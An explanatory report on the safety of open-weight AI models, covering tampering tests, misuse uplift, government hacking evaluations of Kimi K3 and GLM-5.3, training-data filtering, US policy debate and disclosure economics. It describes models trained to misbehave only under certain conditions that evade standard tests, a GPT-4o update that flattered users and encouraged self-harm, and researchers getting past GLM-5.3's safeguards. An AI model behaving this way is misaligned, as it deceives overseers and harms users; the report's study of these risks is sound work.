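| Tampering tests | 7. What would a rigorous benchmark look like? 8. Which modifications reveal the worst case? 9. How can testers find the most informative attacks and defences? 10. How can they test thousands of models? |
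| Staged release | 11. Can attackers reconstruct the part of a model that a developer keeps on its own servers? 12. Can such split models be fast and cheap enough? 13. Are hardware locks or encrypted models practical? |
| Tracing models | 14. Which watermarks survive modification? 15. How can researchers work out the ancestry of models on a large scale? 16. Can developers prove how they trained a model? |

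Researchers can work on the tampering tests with weights alone, but the questions about training data are much harder to answer without data and code. Casper and colleagues give the example of filtering dangerous biology out of training data, which worked well in the Deep Ignorance experiments but, according to a risk study by OpenAI, not in gpt-oss. The two cases are difficult to compare precisely because model cards often leave out how much text a developer removed or how much computing it used for filtering.

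This is why they argue for openness about methods, evaluations and risk management as well as weights. They checked what developers had reported about ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. No report mentioned training against tampering, releasing in stages or tracing copies. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to do harm. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Some developers also make outside testing harder through legal terms that don't protect good-faith researchers.

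### Missing safety evaluations and missing base models

DeepSeek published V4 without safety evaluations, so outsiders could test it only after the release, when it was too late to recall the weights if they found a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss models in the same way, because people keep the copies they download.

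Outsiders' test results are also hard to compare. Latif and colleagues warn that unsafe-answer rates from different judges are not interchangeable, so 10% in one paper may be no better than 20% in another. If a developer published its prompts, judging instructions and the model's answers, everyone else would have a common starting point.

A second gap arises when a developer releases only the post-trained model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba did not release a base model for Qwen 3 32B either. Researchers could have used gpt-oss's base model to measure what OpenAI's biology filter achieved before the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Instead, they first have to train the refusals away, and they can't be sure how much that extra training changed.

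*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compares the post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 with its base model, which is possible because DeepSeek released both. In two insecure-code training runs that shared a random seed, the post-trained model was still well behaved at step 8, and the base model stayed well behaved until step 36. One pair of runs is too little to conclude that post-training makes a model more fragile, but researchers can't try the same comparison with gpt-oss because its base model was not released.

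### Finding hidden behaviour without the data

A developer, or someone who tampers with its data, could train a model to behave badly only in certain circumstances. This can also happen by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave almost no bad answers on the standard tests. When the researchers added instructions that set up a coding task, the rate of bad answers rose tenfold, to 0.41%. They found the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

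Testers can easily miss behaviour this rare. If 0.41% of answers are bad, testers need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, assuming they have thought of the right circumstances to test. At a tenth of that rate, they need about 7,300. Anyone who knew that the training data contained insecure code would try coding tasks first, but testers without the data have to guess from an unlimited range of circumstances.

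Researchers who have a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can also run both versions on the same ordinary text and compare their internal activations. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a bias in the activations on the first few tokens, even when the text is unrelated to the training, and this bias can reveal what the training was about. The method has worked on models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned on a single subject, but it might well fail if the planted examples were a small part of a large and varied training set. It also requires the earlier version, which is another reason a missing base model matters.

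Researchers can sometimes find hidden behaviour without the training data, but failing to find any does not rule it out. Having the data would help a great deal, but it would not be conclusive, because trillions of tokens are too many to read and a developer with something to hide could leave the planted examples out of what it publishes. Outsiders would then need proof that the published data produced the model, which is the last problem on Casper and colleagues' list. Current methods of proof require far too much computation for large models.

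### Whether results from small models carry over

Most of the experiments that need data or checkpoints used models with about 7 billion weights. The strongest open-weight models have more than a trillion, so the results may not apply to them. In the Qwen3 experiment, reasoning added 9.1 points to the unsafe-answer rate at 1.7 billion weights but only 1.7 points at 8 billion, though size may not be the whole explanation because the two larger models also ran at lower numerical precision. Some questions can't be studied on small models at all. For example, researchers can't test whether a model would deceive its users during a long task if it can't carry out the task.

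The objection is weaker where researchers can check a result on a large model, as they did when they reproduced emergent misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. They can find a cause in OLMo, whose training data they have, and then fine-tune a large open-weight model on similar examples to see whether they have the same effect. This works for post-training, which is comparatively cheap, but not for Tice and colleagues' experiment on removing text about AI from pretraining data. Nobody outside the developers has the pretraining data of a trillion-weight model, and few could afford to train one again.

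Larger fully open models are becoming more feasible. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes new open training software from Ai2 and a test of it on 512 GPUs with a mixture-of-experts model of 1.2 trillion weights. The test did not produce a finished model. Researchers could find out sooner whether the OLMo results hold at that scale if DeepSeek or Moonshot published a few checkpoints from post-training. They could then run the same harmful requests on each checkpoint and see whether preference training weakens the refusals of a very large model too.

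## How each released part changes the risk of misuse

The access that lets researchers examine and adapt a model also lets other people use it to do harm. How much danger a release adds depends on what those people could do before. Misuse uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a release gives someone, compared with what they already had. If a group would succeed at an attack with probability b using its existing tools, and with probability r once it also has the new model, then

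uplift = r − b

The answer depends heavily on the baseline, b. Suppose the group would succeed 5% of the time with a search engine alone, 18% with the best earlier open-weight model and 20% with the new one. The new model adds 15 points over the search engine but only 2 over the earlier model, which anyone could already download. The second figure is the right one for judging a single release. But ten successive releases could each add 2 points, raising the success rate by 20 points in total, without any one of them looking dangerous.

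Most published figures for open-weight models measure what a model can do in a test, and real harm has to be inferred from that. The US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body, is still taking comments on its draft guide to evaluating uplift, with a deadline of 22 February 2027.

### Who gains from each part

| Released part | Who gains | Measured | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with enough GPUs, at once | What the models can do in tests | How much real harm follows |
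| Training recipe | Groups able to train large models, or to train existing ones further | How much post-training added to one model's hacking ability | How many groups could repeat it |
| Training data | Groups that train models, and anyone curious about what a filter removed | The effect of leaving dangerous text out of small models | The effect of publishing the data |
| Serving software | Everyone who runs the model, whatever their purpose | The price of an attempted attack | How many more attacks a lower price brings |

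Weights carry the most risk because people can use them without anything else from the developer. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, and it cannot monitor for misuse or block accounts as it could with a closed model. The clearest harm so far is synthetic child sexual abuse material, which Casper and colleagues report is most commonly made with modified open-weight image models.

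There is less evidence on language models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case shows misuse but does not measure uplift, because nobody knows how the attacker would have fared with another tool. The attacker may also have used a hosted version of the model instead of downloading it.

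### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the models could become in the hands of malicious users (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Researchers trained the models further to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology training used tasks related to creating threats and gave the models access to a web browser. The hacking training used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

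The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This kind of test is more informative than asking the finished model dangerous questions, because it does not depend on refusals that other people might undo. But OpenAI's team worked for a limited time with 2025 methods, while anyone who downloaded the weights can keep trying with later ones. And the open-weight comparison uses the 18% baseline from the example above, so it cannot show how much open-weight models have added in total.

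### The hacking ability of Kimi K3

Governments have published more tests in hacking than in any other field. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told where each flaw is and has to turn it into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate stages such as making the program crash.

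K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. K3's entire score came from the intermediate stages, and it never reached the last stage, running the attacker's own code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end, so these results are weak evidence of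 how the models would perform against a well-guarded company.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. For a criminal who can't get past them, the best tool before K3 may well have been GLM-5.2. In testing, K3 got six steps further in the network than GLM-5.2 and scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

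### How far open-weight models trail

If open-weight models reach today's closed frontier in a few months, defenders have that long to prepare. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. It gave each model an ability score and each test question a difficulty score, choosing the values that best explained which models solved which questions. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To convert the gap into months, CAISI then checked when the leading American models had passed V4-Pro's level.

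The exact figure is doubtful. V4-Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests, so the lag comes mostly from the other three, where it was 33 to 39 points behind. CAISI built two of those three itself, and outsiders can't repeat the one with private questions. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking tasks on V4-Pro and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest. Finally, a single number for ability combines hacking with mathematics, although an attacker cares only about hacking.

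CAISI can fairly answer some of this. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and unpublished questions can't have leaked into the training data. Several of the tests on which V4-Pro did well, especially in mathematics, are now so easy for top models that they could not reveal a gap. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report, and CAISI's reading is that those tests would imply a lag of only two months.

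UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only hacking, using 70 short tasks and simulated networks. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used the length of the tasks each model can complete to estimate how far open models lag behind the frontier in general.

| Who measured | Model | What they measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 |
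| UK AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attack on a simulated network | More than 7 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Mozilla | Open models in general | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |

The lag is longer on the simulated network than on short tasks. UK AISI could not tell whether the models got stuck there because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. It also warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump that closed models made in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders.

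### GLM-5.3 and the value of a recipe

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, a team at Anthropic reported that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against Claude with its safeguards on (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

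Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution. CAISI separately called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, which supports the ranking but does not show that the model matches Mythos Preview. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but was possibly harder to trick than other Chinese models. Prompt-based tests of safeguards matter less for open weights, though, because, as CAISI noted, people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

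GLM-5.3 is also the best available evidence of how much a training recipe would help an attacker. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. Its scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled, and Z.ai writes that this ability developed faster than the company had expected. A group with a similar base model and Z.ai's full recipe might have got the same improvement. But Z.ai also released the trained model, so an ordinary criminal doesn't need the recipe.

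A training recipe is more useful to a group that wants something nobody has released, such as a stronger model trained in secret. Only a few companies and governments can pretrain a very large model, but more groups can do post-training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would cost about $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, although a group would also need skilled people and suitable training problems. Withholding the post-training data and software therefore probably slows a group with moderate resources more than a government.

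### Cheaper attempts

UK AISI's tests give a rough idea of the effect of lower running costs. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 therefore buys 11 attempts with Opus 4.5 and 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, and more attempts don't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step. But on short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28.

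Repeated attempts help when success is partly luck. If K3's true success rate on the network attack is one in ten, 22 tries give it a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, the first few failures might alert someone.

These prices reflect the model's design and the developer's pricing as well as its software, and UK AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' machines, so its real costs may have differed. Published serving code, like DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, has the narrower effect of making it cheaper to run the model privately, where nobody is watching. Anyone can already buy cheap tokens from DeepSeek, but the company could in principle notice an attack. The code makes private use cheaper by the same amount for a hospital or a security team, and nobody has measured whether they or attackers respond more.

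### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Withholding training data from the public does little to prevent misuse, since most of the text is already on the web. Leaving dangerous material out of training could make the weights safer to release, because an attacker can't extract what the model never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, added after pretraining, had lasted less than a tenth as long.

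The protection failed when somebody supplied the information in the prompt or through a search tool, because the models could still read and use it. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Models of this size are too weak to help much with a real weapon, so the experiment measured their knowledge as a stand-in for danger.

The failure of the filter used for gpt-oss may be compatible with these results. OpenAI's biology model could browse the web, and filtering had also failed in *Deep Ignorance* when the model had access to outside information. gpt-oss is also far better at understanding text than that study's model, which has 6.9 billion weights. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science has a more lasting effect than removing a niche topic or trying to shape a habit such as refusing requests.

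The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model from a team led by the Arc Institute in California, applied the same idea to genomes. They left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model was indeed poor at predicting such viruses' sequences. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) later found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. When asked to pick out coronavirus variants that evade immunity, the retrained model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

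Filtering training data is least promising for hacking, the field where open-weight models have improved most. A model needs to understand software flaws to fix them, so the texts that teach attack and defence overlap almost completely.

### Whether to publish the filter

Outsiders can judge a filter only if they know what it does. With its rules and the removed documents, they could count the harmless papers it discarded and the dangerous ones it missed. But the same documents would help someone planning an attack find dangerous material. Even a fully open release with the dangerous text taken out reveals a little, because anyone can compare the published data with the web and see which subjects are missing.

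Developers could publish the fields a filter covers, the share of text it removed, its error rates on a sample and the computing it used without identifying any particular document. An independent body could check the documents in private. No experiment has measured how much an attacker would gain from a published filter. The gain is probably small for text that a search engine finds in seconds, but it would be larger if experts had sorted obscure papers by how dangerous they are.

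### The American debate over restrictions

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, senior US officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open-weight models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the *New York Times* report on these discussions.

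Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that open weights bring competition and lower prices, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can be breached too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules penalising open-weight models would give other countries the lead in them.

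In arguing for action, the House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They say a model is harder to remove because companies can rename it and build it into other products. They also estimate that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

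The *Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signalled to reporters that he did not support a ban, according to Fortune (2026). In a post on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought one. He wrote that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop criminals, because they rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He wants limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

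The letter argues that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to reach people. The letter's argument is much stronger for software, where a program's makers can often release a fix within days. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical programs, but they had a head start of about five months because Anthropic had withheld the model.

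The administration backed away from restrictions. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that its framework for testing models before release is voluntary and left out open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described plans to include the powerful ones. Meanwhile, the government began promoting American AI. The national cyber director said he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that in September Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

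By 18 November the US government had not restricted any Chinese AI company, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials were instead discussing a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to name on their websites the Chinese models they use. The rule would apply to the companies that use the models, so the developers could continue to withhold their training data and safety tests. Two days later the House committees called for an American alternative, better tracking of which models are running where, and penalties for illicit distillation.

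## Cost figures, licences and timing as strategic signals

The law requires very little public disclosure of how developers trained a model. Developers decide whether to publish a training cost, what to demand from companies that resell the model, and how soon to release the weights. Investors, officials and competitors try to infer what a developer has left out. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s, usually by considering a company that knows its own value better than investors do.

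### When silence means bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that investors should assume the worst about a silent company if disclosure costs nothing, the company cannot lie, and everyone knows it has the information. Suppose a company could be worth $1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 billion, and investors consider each value equally likely.

1. If companies of every value stayed silent, investors would value each at the average, $3 billion. Companies worth $4 billion or $5 billion would gain by disclosing.
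2. Once they disclose, a silent company must be worth $1, 2 or 3 billion, or $2 billion on average. The $3 billion company now gains by disclosing.
3. The average for silent companies falls to $1.5 billion, so the $2 billion company discloses too.
4. Only the $1 billion company is left, and investors know what it is worth.

Economists call this chain unravelling. Investors can work through it in advance, so they don't have to wait for companies to disclose one after another.

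The chain stops early if disclosure is expensive enough, for example because competitors would learn something useful. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. If disclosure costs $1.2 billion, the companies worth $5 billion and $4 billion still disclose. The $3 billion company stays silent because disclosing would leave it worth only $1.8 billion. Investors value it at $2 billion if it stays silent, since they can't distinguish it from the two less valuable companies.

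Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also fails when outsiders don't know whether a company has the information. Suppose that disclosure is free again but half of all companies don't know their own value. The ones that know they are worth $1 billion or $2 billion can hide among them, and investors value a silent company at

(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ $2.6 billion

Here 0.5 is the share of companies that lack the information, and these companies are worth $3 billion on average. The 0.2 is the share that know they are worth either $1 billion or $2 billion.

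Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine the two explanations by giving each company a cost of disclosure that only the company knows. A company without the information is simply one whose cost is infinite. If x is a company's value, c its cost and P the value that investors put on a silent company, then

P = the average of x among companies with x < P + c

In this model, a company may withhold good news because the cost of disclosing it is high. It may also publish bad news if customers or regulators would penalise silence. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts. Many of those forecasts were unfavourable, which older models with a single fixed disclosure cost can't explain.

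They also show that a cost does not always stop the unravelling. In the example above, a cost of $0.4 billion would still leave only the $1 billion company silent. The effect of a cost depends on the size of the gaps between companies. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a case in which companies differ only in how old their information is. The older the information, the less another day matters, so any cost at all leaves the companies with the oldest information silent.

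### What DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek has published training costs for its V3 and R1 models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the Nvidia H800 GPU hours used in each training stage and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. *DeepSeek-R1* does the same for R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
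| V3: training on longer passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3: total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: 512 GPUs for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: 512 GPUs for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1: total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Some observers doubted the V3 figure, but it passes the checks that outsiders can make. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate take 2.664 million hours, or 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 GPUs. The usual rule of thumb gives the arithmetic for pretraining as

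6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Each GPU would have had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of the H800's peak at 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek did much of the work at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computing.

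The figure is a credible estimate of the rent for one successful run. DeepSeek says plainly that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and data preparation. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't list the cost of training that model. The rental price also doesn't reflect the cost of owning a cluster. At an illustrative $30,000 per GPU, 2,048 GPUs would cost $61 million, though the owner could use them again for the next model.

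R1's $294,000 figure leaves out even more, because DeepSeek started from V3's base model. Adding V3's pretraining and its training on longer passages raises the total to 2.93 million GPU-hours, or $5.86 million. DeepSeek also tried the method first on a 30-billion-weight model, using older A100 GPUs, and gives no cost for those experiments. It describes R1's 80-hour run as "about 4 days", but four full days would be 96 hours and add about $16,000. The $294,000 figure is still meaningful to outsiders, since anyone can download V3's base model and start from the same point.

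Other developers also publish figures for only part of their work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about $530,000 for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 GPUs for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, but no cost for the 7.5 trillion tokens of further pretraining that came before. For gpt-oss it lists 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs, which at $2 an hour is $4.2 million, less than V3 cost. OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year, so a company with very high costs can still have a cheap final run.

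Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are far higher than its published figures. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times the $5.576 million published for V3. That estimate covers machines for research, for serving users and for the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, so it greatly overstates the cost of V3. The published figure understates the cost of building a company that can train V3 to a similar degree.

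### How investors read the figure

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value 33 days after V3's weights came out. The usual explanation is that investors expected American companies to buy fewer chips if a leading model could cost less than $6 million.

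DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 had been public for a month before the January fall, so it can't have caused the fall by itself. R1 was new, and it made a little-known company look like a serious rival to OpenAI. But DeepSeek published no cost for R1 until the peer-reviewed version of the paper in September, so anyone who wanted a cost figure in January had to use V3's.

A fair comparison would have set V3 beside another single training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train and performed about as well as V3 or worse. At $2 an hour, that run would cost $62 million, 11 times as much as V3's. Nearly all of the difference comes from the models' design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. The elevenfold gap is large, but much smaller than the gap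 between $5.6 million and an American company's annual budget for data centres.

The figure also became part of the debate about export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes V3 as evidence that restrictions on chip sales can't completely stop a country from developing models close to the leading ones. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. These claims are compatible, because a company short of chips has a strong reason to economise on GPU-hours and may still be held back by the shortage.

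### What V4's missing figure suggests

DeepSeek published training costs for V3 and R1, so readers had reason to expect a figure for V4, but it gave none. Dye's explanation for such silence, that a firm may not have the information, doesn't fit because DeepSeek must know roughly how many GPU-hours the run took. The number could be unflattering, or publishing it could harm DeepSeek in some other way.

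Scaling up V3's pretraining by the number of active weights and tokens gives an idea of the size for V4-Pro:

2.664 million × (49 × 33) / (37 × 14.8) ≈ 7.9 million GPU-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the successful run would have cost about $16 million, assuming the same chips and efficiency. At half that efficiency, it would have cost about $31 million, half the cost of Llama 3.1 at the same rate. The developer would probably not have found the cost of the successful run embarrassing.

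DeepSeek had more to lose from the details around the figure. A figure in GPU-hours is normally reported with the name of the chip. Nvidia chips would raise questions in Washington about how DeepSeek got them. They would also disappoint people in China, where, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4*, the company faced more pressure than any other to show that Chinese chips were good enough. Readers might also ask about the failed training in 2025, and the EU could use the figure to decide whether V4 has crossed its threshold for systemic risk.

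DeepSeek's audience had also changed. Insiders told the Chinese news site 36Kr that the company opened itself to outside investors in mid-April 2026, days before V4 came out. Such investors can ask to see a company's accounts privately, so it has less reason to impress them with a published figure. All of these reasons are inferences from DeepSeek's situation.

DeepSeek did publish one unfavourable fact about its hardware. In a footnote to the V4 announcement, it said that a shortage of high-end computing was limiting the Pro service, and that prices should drop considerably once Huawei shipped new servers later in the year. Customers would have noticed the slow service anyway, and the footnote gave them a reason to wait for lower prices.

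Unravelling also requires people to agree on which values are good, and they don't agree about training costs. A company can publish a low figure to show efficiency or a high one to show that it can afford a huge run, and the latter may be why Meta published Llama 3.1's 30.84 million GPU hours. Without an agreed ranking, the chain in the example can't start, so the silence about V4's cost is weak evidence of anything bad.

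The logic applies better to V4's missing safety evaluations. Nearly everyone prefers a model that refuses dangerous requests, and DeepSeek knows how to run the tests because it ran them for R1. Publishing good results would have taken almost no effort. DeepSeek may not have tested V4 at all, but a company that chooses not to run tests it could easily run deserves less benefit of the doubt than one that can't run them.

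### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and began selling access that day through its apps and API. It promised to release the weights by 27 July and did so on that date, as Chang (2026) confirms in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot said it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to settle technical details and make the release reliable. This is plausible, since Moonshot helped prepare vLLM for K3. But Moonshot was also the only seller for those eleven days. It could not fully use that advantage because demand exceeded its computing capacity and it had to pause new sign-ups.

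Moonshot's eleven-day delay was ordinary for a Chinese model. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they release them at all. It thinks that early delays were mostly for safety reviews and that commercial reasons are now much more likely. But the length of a delay isn't enough to tell which reason applies. Z.ai cited safety when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and safety could explain Moonshot's eleven days equally well.

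Moonshot admitted in the same announcement that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, and DeepSeek had made a similar admission about V4. Such admissions reveal little, because anyone can test the model within hours and find the gap. Training efficiency is much harder to check. Moonshot reported an improvement of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, but nobody can convert that ratio into GPU-hours without K2's own figure.

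### The licence for companies that sell access

K2's July 2025 licence added one condition to the MIT licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted in Willison, 2026). The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, keeps this rule under the new name and adds a more important one for hosts.

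The new rule applies to any company that gives others access to a language model and lets them control the inputs, settings or training data. If the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million from all sources, including those unrelated to K3, over any 12 months, they must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

| Who uses K3 | Needs an agreement? |
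|---|---|
| A bank that runs it only for its own staff | No |
| A large software company that builds it into one feature and doesn't sell model access | No, but may have to display the name |
| A start-up with $5 million in revenue that sells access to K3 | No |
| Amazon or Microsoft, selling access through the cloud | Yes |
| A website that only passes requests to another company's K3 service | No |

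An analysis in the newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold comically low, because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. K3's size makes the condition matter more, because few customers can afford to run a model with 2.8 trillion weights themselves, so most have to use a host.

Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) cites three people familiar with the talks, who said in late August that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on the three companies' clouds. K2's licence had required only a label, not payment. The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides had yet to agree on data access and on how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot already had similar agreements with some smaller platforms.

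Moonshot's finances explain the change fairly well. The company raised more than $2 billion in May and is preparing a possible listing in Hong Kong, where investors will want to see revenue. But it can't simply close its models. Interconnected recounts that the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot opened the later ones.

The licence also gives the US government a transaction to regulate. An American host that downloads weights under the MIT licence has no dealings with the developer, and Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat such a download as a transfer of information exempt from controls. The Commerce Department could try to block a revenue-sharing contract, however, and sanctions on Moonshot would make one illegal. The Treasury Secretary had already said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade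 blacklist.

### Llama 4's leaderboard entry

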